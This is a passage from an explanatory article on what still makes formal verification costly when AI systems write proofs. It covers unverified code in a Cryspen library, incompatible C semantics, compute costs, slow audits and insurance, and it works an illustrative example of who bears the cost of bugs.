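He also describes how such a plan can fail if a company leaves the wrong code unverified. A partly verified library by the company Cryspen produced different keys from the same input on different machines, because on some ARM processors it used a faulty substitute for a missing hardware feature. The proofs did not cover that part of the library.

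### What remains expensive

Experts still have to compare the definitions in a proof with reality. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, suggests making this easier by using programming languages that can be described in a few pages instead of tens of thousands of pages. That would help new projects more than existing code. Existing code also has the problem that proofs made with different tools often do not fit together. There are dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C and related matters, such as how memory works, according to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*. A company that buys one proof about its program and another about its operating system may have to pay someone to connect them.

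Computing costs money too, though sometimes not much. Inc. Russia reports that a tool by the researcher Chuyue Sun and her colleagues completed a verification project for the Signal protocol in half a day for under $500. A similar task had previously taken three specialists five months. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem run to about 180 million lines, and Anthropic expects better models and reused proofs to make such work significantly cheaper, according to RBC-Ukraine. Even a small cost can recur, however, if every change to a program needs hours of new proving.

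Approval can take longer than the proof, so an AI agent that repairs a proof overnight saves little time if the audit remains slow. An aircraft supplier that uses agents to write proofs must still justify its method under DO-333 before it can leave out tests. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but Inc. Russia reports that Apple's engineers are cautious about updating the code because audits take so long.

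Someone with the authority to decide also has to approve the specification's wording and answer for it if it is wrong. Insurance may not cover the risk. Connor Deeks, who runs an AI software company, told The Register that insurers are wary of AI-written code, Futurism reports.

Kleppmann notes that users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. In the illustrative example, if $40 million of the $50 million loss fell on customers, the proof would save the company only $0.4 million, so the company would have no financial reason to spend $1.12 million on it. If the company had to compensate its customers, the proof would be worth buying.
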